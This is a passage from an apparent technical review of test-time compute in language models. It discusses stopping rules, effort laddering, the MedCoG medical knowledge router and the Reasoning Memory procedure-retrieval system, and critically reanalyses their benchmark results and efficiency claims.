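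Gema and colleagues got different results depending on how they varied the length of reasoning. In one experiment, they set the reasoning budget. In the other, they let the model choose, took five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as answers got longer when the model chose the length, but there was no such fall when the budget was set. On logic puzzles, longer answers were consistently worse when models chose the length, while results with set budgets were mixed. As with the earlier comparisons of long and short answers, only the experiments with set budgets can show whether extra thinking does harm.

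Another task asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Adding examples of 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt largely prevented this. These examples are episodic knowledge, so relevant information mostly kept extra thinking from making predictions worse. In the fruit questions, irrelevant information caused the harm, and Gema and colleagues point out that retrieval systems often return documents only loosely related to the question.

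All these tasks were designed to expose failures, and the same study found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The decline is real for some models and tasks, but these results are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

### Stopping when the answer settles

A system that cannot predict how much thinking a question needs can monitor the model's progress instead. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* that reasoning models often reach an answer early and then use many tokens to check it. On one set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of 2,700 tokens but could typically give the right answer after 830.

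Their system interrupts the reasoning at regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, and adds a sentence that makes the model state a final answer at once. It records the answer, deletes the interruption and lets the model continue. It then measures how many of the last w answers match the latest one:

C = (number of the last w answers that match the latest) / w

The model stops thinking when C, the share of the last w recorded answers that match the latest one, reaches a threshold τ. Suppose w is 5, τ is 0.8 and the recorded answers are 12, 15, 18, 18, 18 and 18. Four of the last five match the latest, so C is 0.8 and the system returns 18. The system ignores any recorded answer that contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm", which suggests the model is still unsure.

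For methods that make several attempts, Certaindex measures agreement between the attempts:

certainty = (log n − H) / log n

Here n is the number of attempts and H is the entropy of their answers. Certainty is 1 if all the attempts agree and 0 if they all differ. If eight attempts split six to two between two answers, certainty is about 0.73. The system stops sampling on questions where certainty is high and can use the compute on others.

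In tests of three distilled DeepSeek models on mathematics problems, the rule saved 11% to 29% of tokens at the same accuracy when the model followed a single line of reasoning. With several attempts, it saved 9% to 52%. Stopping at the first right answer, at 830 tokens instead of 2,700, would save more, about 70%, but identifying that answer requires an answer key. Certaindex only detects that the answer has stopped changing. Fu and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a stable answer will be close to the one the model would have given in the end, though it may still be wrong.

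Zhou and colleagues tested a stopping rule based on hesitation, changing answers and falling confidence. It saved more compute but lost some accuracy, reaching 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the compute.

### Cheaper answers or better ones

Most of this evidence suggests that choosing how long to think on each question gives the same accuracy with less compute. Using the same compute would raise accuracy only if the saved tokens improved answers elsewhere. A 29% saving, if reused this way, is worth about half a doubling of compute, or about 4.5 points on o1's AIME curve. Where accuracy has plateaued, the saving would lower the cost without raising accuracy.

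Fu and colleagues tested the second benefit directly. They ran their system as a service that had to answer many requests by a deadline, and it moved compute from easy questions to hard ones. When the same share of requests met the deadline, its accuracy was only 0.7% to 2% higher than that of two other systems.

Larger gains are possible when software can check the answer. Sun and colleagues used their recorded runs to calculate the effect of "laddering", in which a model tries every task at its lowest effort and retries at its highest only if the first attempt fails the check. Compared with a single attempt at the highest effort, laddering would raise GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%. All eight models would solve more tasks, but four would cost more to run. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, the median cost saving would be 15.5%.

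This comparison favours laddering, because it allows a second attempt and the baseline does not. A control experiment on DeepSWE allows a fairer one:

| Attempts by GPT-5.6-sol | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Extra high, then extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 |

In every row, the model makes the second attempt only if the first fails. Two attempts at top effort solve the most tasks, so laddering does not raise the maximum. But a developer who randomly assigned about half the tasks two low-effort attempts and the rest two at extra high would spend the same on average as with laddering and solve about 69% of tasks, about 7 points less than laddering does. The same calculation gives laddering an advantage of about 5 to 7 points for three of the other four models and almost none for GLM-5.2. With a reliable check,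 choosing effort task by task can improve accuracy at equal cost.

Most questions have no such check. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to choose an effort level from the task description alone, the results were not consistently better than with randomly assigned levels.

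## MedCoG, a medical system that chooses among three types of knowledge

Effort settings and stopping rules change how long a model reasons, but they add no knowledge beyond what is in its weights. MedCoG, which Zhao and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, also chooses what knowledge to supply. It answers multiple-choice medical questions with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-4o first judges what help each question needs, and the system then adds medical facts, past cases, both or neither. This should save money on questions that need no help and keep distracting material out of the prompt. The paper's main claim is that earlier methods would have to spend about six times as much to reach the same accuracy.

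### One question, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, a 68-year-old man has diabetes, diseased arteries and pain in his right side. An ultrasound shows that his right ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, has widened, which suggests a blockage. The options are a narrowed kidney artery, an enlarged prostate, an aneurysm (a bulge) in the common iliac artery, and a narrowed urethra. The correct answer is the aneurysm, which presses on the ureter.

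GPT-4o first gives the question three scores between 0 and 1. This question scored 0.6 for complexity (how much multi-step reasoning it needs), 0.8 for familiarity (how typical the case is) and 0.7 for knowledge density (how much the answer depends on specialised facts).

The system compares each score with a threshold, which the researchers chose by testing values on 50 training questions. The result determines one of five strategies:

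| Scores above their thresholds | Strategy |
|---|---|
| None | Answer directly |
| Complexity only | Structured reasoning |
| Familiarity but not knowledge density | Structured reasoning with past cases |
| Knowledge density but not familiarity | Structured reasoning with facts |
| Familiarity and knowledge density | Structured reasoning with both |

MedCoG used both in the man's case. The facts come from PrimeKG, a knowledge graph with over 4 million links between entries such as genes, drugs, diseases and body parts. Searching with the whole question would return much irrelevant material, so GPT-4o writes short queries and guesses the answer to each. One query asked what could widen the right ureter, and the guess was an aneurysm of the common iliac artery. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, picks out the medical terms in the query and the guess, and software finds the shortest chains of links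 between the two sets of terms. GPT-4o then judges whether the chains are sufficient and can revise its queries up to twice.

The chains were little help in this case. One led from the ureter through "lateral structure", the kidney, a gene and vehicle emissions to peripheral arterial disease. None mentioned an aneurysm, let alone one pressing on a ureter. GPT-4o had named the aneurysm in its first guess, before any search, so the idea came from its weights.

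The system searches a bank of solved exam questions, which has 1,402 for the MedQA test, and retrieves the five most similar cases. One of the five was about a woman whose ureter had widened after an operation. Its solution explained that nearby structures can block a ureter by pressing on it or injuring it, which is much closer to the information needed to answer the question.

In structured reasoning, GPT-4o lists the main links between the symptoms and a diagnosis, reasons through them, and picks an option. Zhao and colleagues call this procedural knowledge, but the system gives GPT-4o the same instruction for every question instead of retrieving a method suited to the type of problem.

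### Results on 473 hard questions

The main test used hard subsets of five question collections. MedQA comes from US licensing exams and MedMCQA from Indian medical entrance exams. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are general tests with medical sections, and PubMedQA contains yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts. The MMLU subset has 73 questions and the others have 100 each.

| Method (all with GPT-4o) | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | PubMedQA | Average |
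|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.0% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 21.0% | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Structured reasoning | 41.0% | 35.0% | 35.6% | 37.0% | 10.0% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning with cases | 42.0% | 30.0% | 32.9% | 41.0% | 12.0% | 31.6% |
| Reasoning with facts | 37.0% | 28.0% | 30.1% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 28.6% |
| Reasoning with both | 50.0% | 32.0% | 28.8% | 36.0% | 19.0% | 33.2% |
| MedCoG, with routing | 52.0% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 44.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
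| AFlow | 48.0% | 31.0% | 38.4% | 37.0% | 18.0% | 34.5% |

AFlow was the best of ten earlier methods. It searches for a good sequence of model calls, then uses that sequence for every question in a collection.

The fairest test of routing compares MedCoG with the version that always supplies both facts and cases, because the two share the same model and sources. MedCoG scored 4.3 points higher on average and used about a fifth less compute. It led on all five subsets, which would happen by chance once in 32 times if the two methods were equally good.

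Facts alone lowered the average by about 3 points, and cases alone left it almost unchanged. Using both raised scores on MedQA and PubMedQA but lowered them on the other three subsets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that past cases help the model understand the graph's abstract chains. Part of MedCoG's advantage comes from these differences between subsets. A developer who picked the best fixed strategy for each subset would average 36.1%, only 1.4 points less than MedCoG, but would need to know the results in advance.

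### What the hard questions measure

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, built the hard subsets from questions that fewer than half of the models they tested had answered correctly. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, scores 88% on the full MedQA set and 32% on the hard subset. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of difficulty may be circular.

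Random guessing would average about 24% on the five subsets, slightly more than GPT-4o scores when it answers directly. On PubMedQA, which has three possible answers, guessing would score 33%, well above MedCoG's 20%. When questions are selected so that most of a model's original answers are wrong, a method can gain points just by changing many of them. This selection also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, since good models tend to fail those. Reviewers removed 21 invalid questions, five of them for wrong answer keys, but some may remain.

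Routing made almost no difference on the full MedQA set, which was not selected this way. MedCoG answered 90.0% of its 1,273 questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for structured reasoning alone, a gain of six questions. Adding graph facts to every question lost 27 right answers.

Some of the baselines were also too low. Zhao and colleagues took their scores from an early version of the benchmark, in which two systems of cooperating medical agents, MedAgents and MDAgents, averaged 25.0% and 20.3% on the five subsets. Plain chain-of-thought prompting averaged 28.0%, so the agents seemed to reduce accuracy. Shao and colleagues later rebuilt both systems to make sure their software read the multiple-choice answers correctly, and ran every method three times. The new averages are 31.6% for MedAgents, 30.7% for MDAgents and 31.1% for chain of thought. On MMLU-Pro alone, both agent systems rose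 from 8% to nearly 40%. AFlow rose slightly to 35.1%, which reduces MedCoG's lead over it to 2.4 points.

A better model can replace much of this system. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 53% on hard MedQA with no outside knowledge, one point more than MedCoG. It did much worse on some of the other subsets when asked for a direct answer, but with a step-by-step prompt it averaged 35.6% across all five. Adding MDAgents raised that average to 38.2%. Shao and colleagues found that o3-mini without agents was about as accurate as GPT-4o with agents, at roughly a tenth of the cost. MedCoG used GPT-4o to answer every question, so its results do not show whether routing would still help a reasoning model.

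### Rebuilding the sixfold claim

To compare methods that differ in both cost and accuracy, Zhao and colleagues fit the logarithmic law to the best earlier methods at each cost. They then work out what those methods would have to spend to match MedCoG. Inference density is that hypothetical cost divided by MedCoG's actual cost:

density = e^((Acc − b) / a) / C

Here Acc is MedCoG's accuracy, C is its cost, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted curve. Zhao and colleagues report a density of 6.2 in the conference version, up from 5.5 in the February preprint.

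The paper does not list the average costs behind this figure, but they can be reconstructed approximately from its efficiency scores. For some methods it gives accuracy divided by cost, which implies these costs per 1,000 questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22.3% | $0.63 |
| Chain of thought | 28.0% | $4.50 |
| AFlow | 34.5% | $50 |
| MedCoG, both sources always on | 33.2% | $33 |
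| MedCoG, with routing | 37.5% | $26 |

The preprint's other scores imply about $14 for Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, and $36 for MultiPersona, in which it plays several experts. A curve through these two methods, AFlow, chain of thought and direct answering is roughly

Acc = 2.7 · ln(C) + 23.7

Each doubling of cost therefore adds about 1.9 points. To reach 37.5%, ln(C) must be about 5.1, so C is about $165. This is 6.3 times MedCoG's $26, close to the published figure.

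No earlier method in the comparison reached 37.5%. The most expensive one on the curve, AFlow, cost $50, so the $165 figure extrapolates the curve to more than three times that amount. In the experiment itself, MedCoG cost 1.9 times less than AFlow and scored 3 points more. The rest of the sixfold factor comes from extrapolating the cost of those extra points.

Because the curve is so flat, small changes in accuracy change the density a lot. One standard error on 473 questions, about 2.2 points, is enough to lower the density to about 3 or raise it to about 14. In the benchmark's new results, chain of thought scores 31.1% instead of 28.0%. At the same cost, that score would give it a density of 3.4 on the original curve, although the method has not changed. Refitting the curve to all the new averages, with costs unchanged, reduces MedCoG's density to about 4.7.

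Zhao and colleagues tried other kinds of curve to answer the objection about curve fitting. MedCoG's density stayed above 2 with every kind and on all five subsets, so a saving of at least twofold is much better supported than a sixfold one.

Comparing accuracy at equal cost avoids the extrapolation. The fitted curve gives 32.5% at $26, so MedCoG is 5 points above it. Majority voting over several chains of thought, a baseline that cost almost exactly the same, scored 30.2%, 7 points below MedCoG. This is the paper's strongest evidence that, for the same budget, selecting knowledge can improve accuracy more than sampling more answers.

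The paper's second measure, inference incremental efficiency, is the number of points gained over chain of thought for each extra dollar:

efficiency = (Acc − Acc_CoT) / (C − C_CoT)

MedCoG gains 0.44 points for each extra dollar spent per 1,000 questions, and AFlow gains 0.14. Calculating this ratio doesn't require a fitted curve, but the ratio favours cheaper methods, because the first dollars bring the largest gains on a logarithmic curve. A method on the curve at MedCoG's cost of $26 would gain 0.21 points per extra dollar, so MedCoG is about twice as efficient as a typical earlier method at that cost.

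The curve also joins different methods, each tested at one level of compute, so it does not show what happens when a single method gets more. The study did not test MedCoG at several levels of compute. Its results are consistent with a one-time shift of the curve, but they do not show whether further gains in accuracy would take less compute.

### The oracle and the router's mistakes

An oracle that picked a successful strategy whenever one existed would score 67% on hard MedQA, an average of 53.5% across the five subsets, and 99.0% on the full MedQA set. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system already has enough knowledge and that its bottleneck is choosing the right strategy.

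That conclusion is too strong, because an oracle's score also includes lucky guesses. The oracle scores 67% on hard MedQA, while five independent random guesses would include the right answer on 76% of questions. Its average across the five subsets is also lower than the 71% that five such guesses would reach. MedCoG's five strategies share a model and tend to make the same mistakes, so they are not independent guesses, but some of their right answers must still be luck, and no router could learn to predict which ones.

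On the 100 hard MedQA questions, all five strategies were right on 18 and all five were wrong on 33, so the choice of strategy mattered only for the other 49. Picking a strategy at random would get about 22 of those right on average, and always supplying both facts and cases got 32. MedCoG's router got 34, which is much better than chance but only two more than always supplying both.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the questions by how the strategies failed. The categories overlap, so one question can appear in several rows.

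| Type of error | What happened | Questions where a strategy made it | Errors by the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of knowing | Only strategies with outside knowledge were right | 13 | 4 |
| Over-reasoning | GPT-4o was right without outside knowledge but wrong with it | 33 | 14 |
| Missed synergy | Facts and cases worked together, but at least one failed alone | 29 | 4 |
| Memory noise | Adding cases made a right answer wrong | 20 | 3 |
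| Graph noise | Adding facts made a right answer wrong | 23 | 10 |
| Information conflict | Facts and cases each worked alone but failed together | 5 | 2 |
| Unsolvable | Every strategy was wrong | 33 | 33 |

Only 13 of the 100 questions needed outside knowledge, meaning that GPT-4o failed without it and succeeded with it. An oracle choosing only between a direct answer and structured reasoning would therefore score 54%, more than MedCoG. The 13 may be an overcount, because three more attempts at the remaining 46 questions would produce some right answers by luck. But some of the 33 unsolvable questions may depend on facts that the graph does not contain. The m1 paper attributed many errors to missing knowledge, but it studied much smaller models, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

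The router failed on 15 questions that another strategy would have solved. On 14 of them, a strategy with less knowledge would have worked. Almost all of MedCoG's avoidable mistakes therefore came from giving GPT-4o more knowledge than it needed, which the system is designed to prevent.

### How irrelevant facts and cases do harm

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of harm in more detail in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They had 18 medical experts check the answers of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US licensing exams. Each model answered with and without 16 retrieved passages. The experts also listed the facts a good answer to each question had to include.

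Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions none did. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually correct fell from 68% to 62%, a difference of 12 answers out of 200. Llama's fell by one point. The experts agreed only moderately about factual correctness, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The models also left out facts they would otherwise have included. When the passages lacked a required fact, Llama included that fact in its answer 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it had no passages. GPT-4o showed a smaller drop, from 58.1% to 56.4%. Retrieval helped when the passages contained the right evidence and the model cited it, raising the figures from 51.9% to 57.1% for Llama and from 63.7% to 66.8% for GPT-4o. A passage on a related subject can therefore draw the answer away from what the model already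 knows, even if the passage contains nothing false.

The effect of retrieval depends heavily on how the model uses the passages. In *MedJudgeRAG* (2026), placing retrieved documents in the prompt lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 10.8 points on MedQA and 9.3 on MedMCQA. A Mistral model lost 2.0 and 4.7 points. When the models judged the evidence for each answer option separately, both did better with the same documents than they had without retrieval.

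Letting a model decide when to search is not enough on its own, either. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA with ReAct, a standard method that alternates between reasoning and using tools. Accuracy fell from 84% to 79%, but reached 87% after reinforcement learning taught the model when to search and what to remember. A second model graded the answers, and 84% is surprisingly high for a model of this size, so the differences between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

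*A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that retrieving passages from medical textbooks significantly improved accuracy. Rewriting the question in textbook language and re-ranking the passages made the evidence more relevant. MedCoG's graph may be an unusually poor source, since its chains often connect two terms through a gene or body part irrelevant to the case.

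Past cases can also mislead the model, and more similar cases don't reliably help more. On PubMedQA, MedCoG scored 12% without cases, 10% with cases from PubMedQA itself and 20% with cases from the two exam collections. Zhao and colleagues think the exam cases contain richer reasoning. But all three scores are below the 33% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence about what makes a case useful.

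*MedCache* (2026) is a clearer example. It uses the records of individual patients. Searching for the records most similar to a question gave an accuracy below 70%, largely because the search often missed the medical specialty that held the evidence. When a router first chose the specialties and then opened only their records, accuracy rose to 94.5%. A small trained router did as well as a language model and was much faster. The task suits routing because each piece of evidence belongs to a known specialty, whereas diagnostic questions aren't labeled by whether they require a fact, a past case or neither.

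### Better ways to decide when help is needed

MedCoG's router relies on a model's ratings of its own needs, and models use the rating scale differently. Zhao and colleagues kept GPT-4o for answering but used other models for the scoring on hard MedQA. With GPT-4o's thresholds, GPT-4o-mini's scores led to 40% accuracy and o3-mini's to 44%. Supplying both facts and cases every time would have scored 50%, so a badly calibrated router was worse than none. GPT-4o-mini rated most cases as unfamiliar and rarely called for past ones, while o3-mini reported high confidence in its facts and rarely called for the graph.

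Setting new thresholds for each scoring model on 50 questions raised these results to 50% and 49%. For Qwen3-8B, new thresholds raised accuracy only from 46% to 47%, although a simple rule based on the lower quartile of its scores reached 52%. The thresholds also depend on future questions being similar to the 50 used to set them, which may not be true in another hospital or for another group of patients.

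A router can instead look for signs of trouble inside the model. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, studied how a model's activations change from layer to layer as it writes each step of its reasoning. In steps that contained factual errors, the activations changed direction more erratically. For each layer l in the middle and later part of the network, their system, PULSE, calculates

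turn(l) = angle(h_l, h_(l+1)) / angle(h_start, h_end)

Here h_l is the average activation in layer l over the tokens of one step, and h_start and h_end are the averages in the first and last layers examined. A large value means a sharp turn between two neighbouring layers. PULSE combines these values with a similar measure of distance, and a small neural network estimates the probability that the step contains an error. If the probability is high, the system retrieves facts and the model rewrites that step.

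PULSE detects errors only moderately well. With Qwen2.5-7B on MedMCQA questions, it caught 86% of the faulty steps, but about half of its alarms were false. Given one faulty step and one correct step, it rated the faulty one as riskier 74% of the time, compared with 61% for a common measure of the model's confidence in the words it generates. On biology questions from another test, PULSE scored 73%, while the confidence measure did no better than chance.

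Across four medical tests, PULSE was as accurate as a system that retrieved facts at every step, with 72% fewer retrievals. Like most methods that choose how long a model thinks, it reduces the work without raising accuracy. Retrieval was also unusually helpful in this experiment. It raised Qwen's score on MedMCQA from 57.0% to 81.7%, but GPT-5.1, a far stronger model, had prepared the collection of facts for each test.

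Other systems route by difficulty alone. Murugesan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory and Reflection Multi-Agent System for Medical Question Answering*, send easy questions to one agent and harder ones to a group. They found that memory, reflection on past mistakes and retrieval worked best together. On hard MedQA, MedCoG's fixed strategies also did best with everything switched on. These results are compatible with MedCoG's argument for selection, because removing a component for every question shows only whether it helps on average. Selection can still improve on using everything by leaving a component out only on the questions where it does harm.

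No one seems to have published a test of MedCoG on a model released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who tried to fix the faults their experts had found. They had the model draft its reasoning before searching, which produced better queries, and they trained a filter on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages. They tested the improved system with nine models, including GPT-5.4, on 2,374 exam questions. It beat ordinary retrieval with every model, but its advantage over no retrieval generally shrank as the models got better and disappeared for the two strongest.

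Those exams mostly test established medicine, which the strongest models have probably already learned. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which language models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. Even a very strong model needs an outside source for such questions, and a useful router would have to identify them without relying on the model's confidence.

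## Reasoning Memory, which retrieves problem-solving procedures

Reasoning Memory, a system from researchers at Meta and the University of California, Los Angeles, looks up a procedure that suits each problem, whereas MedCoG gives GPT-4o the same reasoning instruction for every question. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* that reasoning models keep rediscovering the same techniques because they discard their work after each question. The researchers collected techniques from millions of recorded solutions so that a model could start each attempt with one of them.

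### From recorded solutions to procedures

The solutions come from Nemotron V1, a public Nvidia collection of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to questions. Wu and colleagues kept one solution per question, which left about 3 million in science, 170,000 in mathematics and 34,000 in programming. They had another model, QwQ-32B, split each solution into about ten subquestions that make sense without the original problem. QwQ-32B then wrote a procedure of about 200 tokens for each subquestion, leaving out the calculations and false starts. This produced 32 million pairs of subquestions and procedures.

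One recorded problem is about a museum that prints ticket codes in an unknown number base b. QwQ-32B drew four subquestions from the solution, including how to convert a number from base b to decimal. The procedure for that subquestion is to multiply each digit by the base raised to the power of the digit's position, counting from zero on the right, and add the results.

### One exam problem, step by step

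One AIME 2025 problem is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 for which 17 divides 97 when both numbers are written in base b. The system starts the model's reasoning with a fixed sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem, then uses the model's next sentence as the search query. Here DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote a query about what 17 in base b equals in decimal. The system compared it with the stored subquestions, found the one about converting from base b, and inserted the matching procedure into the reasoning as a hint before the model continued.

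The model rewrote 17 as b + 7 and began to do the same for 97, which is 9b + 7. The solution then follows from 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, which means b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is greater than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49, and the answer is their sum, 70.

The hint covers only the conversion, which the model could probably have done unaided, and omits the decisive step of subtracting 9(b + 7). In another of the paper's successful examples, 834 pupils make up two-thirds of a school, and the system retrieved a procedure for dividing 3.6 by 1.6. The model did not use it and instead multiplied 834 by 3/2. Wu and colleagues suggest that hints guide the model's reasoning more than they provide steps to copy. This is consistent with their tests of smaller stores, in which procedures from programming solutions helped more than procedures from mathematics solutions, even on AIME.

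### Dividing and filtering the attempts

Each attempt gets only one retrieved procedure as a hint, so a question that the model rarely solves with one procedure gets another chance with a different one. With m attempts and k procedures, the system makes m/k attempts per procedure, rounded down. The main settings were 8 attempts with 3 procedures, which gives 2 attempts per procedure, and 30 attempts with 10, which gives 3. Because of the rounding, the first setting uses only 6 of its 8 attempts.

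The system then filters out long attempts, on the theory that an unsure model writes more. If L is the length of an attempt, its score is

score = (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

where L_max and L_min are the longest and shortest attempts at that question. The system drops any procedure whose attempts average 0.1 or less, then keeps the shortest attempts that remain, 4 in the smaller setting and 8 in the larger.

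For example, suppose the attempts take 4,000 and 6,000 tokens with procedure A, 5,000 and 9,000 with B, and 13,000 and 14,000 with C. The average scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.05, so the system drops C and keeps the four attempts with A and B. Its reported accuracy is the share of the remaining attempts that are right, not the result of a vote among them.

### Results on six benchmarks

Wu and colleagues tested three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen3-32B. The benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, 500 MATH problems, the GPQA Diamond science questions and two sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The compute-matched baseline, Length Scaling, makes the same number of attempts as Reasoning Memory and keeps the shortest, but retrieves nothing.

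With 8 attempts, average accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary attempts without retrieval. The table gives averages for the larger setting.

| Subject | Ordinary attempts | Length Scaling, 30 attempts | Reasoning Memory, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.2% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| Science | 51.1% | 54.4% | 56.1% |
| Programming | 31.1% | 35.9% | 40.1% |
| All six benchmarks | 50.0% | 54.9% | 59.8% |

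At 30 attempts, Reasoning Memory scores 9.8 percentage points higher than no retrieval and 4.9 points higher than Length Scaling, which the researchers report as relative gains of 19.5% and 8.9%. Half of the 9.8-point gain therefore comes from making 30 attempts and keeping the short ones, which requires no store of procedures. The 4.9-point gain over Length Scaling better measures what retrieval adds.

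The content of the hint also matters. When the system kept the search query but inserted no procedure, OpenThinker3-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 75.8% to 54.7%. Cutting the solutions into small pieces seems important too. With one procedure per whole solution, the DeepSeek model averaged 43.1% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for the full system and 42.6% for Length Scaling.

Retrieval improved scores least in science, although science questions make up more than 90% of those used to build the store. Reasoning Memory beat Length Scaling in 34 of 36 comparisons, and both exceptions were Qwen3-32B on GPQA. There, Reasoning Memory scored 67.4% against Length Scaling's 69.9% with 8 attempts, and 68.1% against 68.2% with 30. Li and colleagues' experiment with supplied facts suggests that recalling the right facts is a larger obstacle on these questions. Reasoning Memory has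 no router to leave out hints when they are unlikely to help.

### Documents, facts and procedures

Wu and colleagues turned to procedures after a pilot in which ordinary documents did poorly. They gave passages from CompactDS, a web-scale collection of general documents, to three pairs of models, each made up of an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model from the same family. The instruction-tuned models made modest gains. The reasoning models started with much higher scores, but the passages often helped them little or made them worse. In the main tests, CompactDS passages lowered Qwen3-32B's average from 63.4% to 50.7%. Using the opening lines of recorded solutions to similar problems instead lowered it to 54.6%, so storing solutions without cutting and rewriting them is not enough.

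Google search was an exception, raising Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2025 from 58.6% to 76.7%, the same score Reasoning Memory reached with 8 attempts. Google's figure averages all attempts rather than selecting among them, so each answer took much less compute. The researchers limited the search to pages from before 2024 because the default results often contained answers to the test questions. The gain is about five problems out of 30, and the same kind of search raised the other two models' scores by only 0.1 and 3.0 points, so part of Qwen3-32B's gain may be due to chance.

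A second pilot tested whether the kind of knowledge matters. For each question, GPT-5.2 wrote a short paragraph of either background facts or general strategy, with instructions not to reveal the answer or any calculations. Strategy helped more than facts for all six models, but only by 0.8 to 3.3 points on average. Both kinds helped the reasoning models much more than CompactDS passages did. This suggests that relevance matters more than whether the knowledge is factual or procedural, though GPT-5.2 may also have hinted at the solution by what it chose to mention. QwQ-32B, the strongest reasoning model in the pilot, gained only 1.9 points from facts and 2.8 from strategy.

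### What the equal-cost comparison leaves out

The baseline gets the same number of attempts as Reasoning Memory, but not necessarily the same number of tokens. The query and hint add about 300 tokens to an attempt that can run to 32,000, and the search takes less than a second. But a hint can also change how long the model reasons. If hints made the average attempt 20% longer, Reasoning Memory would use about 20% more compute than Length Scaling.

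Building the store also takes a lot of compute. The 32 million procedures come to about 6.7 billion tokens, not counting QwQ-32B's own reasoning or the solutions it was given. That is enough to answer about 22,000 questions at 30 attempts per question and 10,000 tokens per attempt. A service with millions of users would quickly make up for that compute. A smaller model can also write the procedures, since a store written by Qwen3-8B gave nearly the same accuracy (44.8% against 44.9% on three benchmarks).

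That result suggests most of the useful knowledge was already in DeepSeek-R1's solutions. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than the three models tested, so the store may give weaker models what a stronger one worked out. Wu and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had probably trained on versions of the same collection. On the same three benchmarks, it averaged 54.5% with Length Scaling and 54.6% with Reasoning Memory, so retrieval added almost nothing. Even without retrieval, it averaged 53.0%, well above the DeepSeek model's 44.9% with retrieval, although the two models differ in other ways. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that putting procedures in the prompt helped inconsistently and that training the model on them worked better.

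### A higher curve or a steeper one

The two budgets in the main test give a first indication of whether Reasoning Memory makes the curve steeper or only raises it.

| Average over six benchmarks | Length Scaling, 8 | Length Scaling, 30 | Reasoning Memory, 8 | Reasoning Memory, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.5% | 45.7% | 45.5% | 48.3% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 52.6% | 54.0% | 59.3% | 61.4% |
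| Qwen3-32B | 63.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| All three models | 53.3% | 54.9% | 58.0% | 59.8% |

From 8 attempts to 30, which is 1.9 doublings, Length Scaling gained 0.8 points per doubling and Reasoning Memory gained 0.9. Reasoning Memory's curve is higher but has almost the same slope. If Reasoning Memory used only 6 attempts in the smaller setting, it gained about 0.75 points per doubling, slightly less than Length Scaling. For Qwen3-32B, the strongest of the three models, the curve was clearly flatter with retrieval.

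Because Length Scaling improves so slowly with more compute, a small gain from retrieval can replace a lot of it. At its measured slope, Length Scaling would need about 400 attempts per question to match Reasoning Memory with 8. Like MedCoG's sixfold saving, this figure extrapolates far beyond the data, and Length Scaling might level off before it catches up.

Wu and colleagues also ran the DeepSeek model with 20 to 100 attempts on three of the benchmarks, comparing two ways of using a larger budget. One made 20 attempts with each procedure and added procedures as the budget grew. The other always used 20 procedures and increased the attempts with each from one to five. Using all 20 procedures worked better. On AIME 2024 and the older programming set, accuracy rose with every increase in budget and ended clearly above Length Scaling. On GPQA, extra attempts helped little, and accuracy never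 reached the 46.1% from the main test with 30 attempts.

The researchers describe the gap between Reasoning Memory and Length Scaling as consistent across budgets, which again suggests that retrieval raises the whole performance curve. On mathematics and programming, performance also had not visibly plateaued by 100 attempts, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the test covered one small model.

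### Agents that write their own strategies

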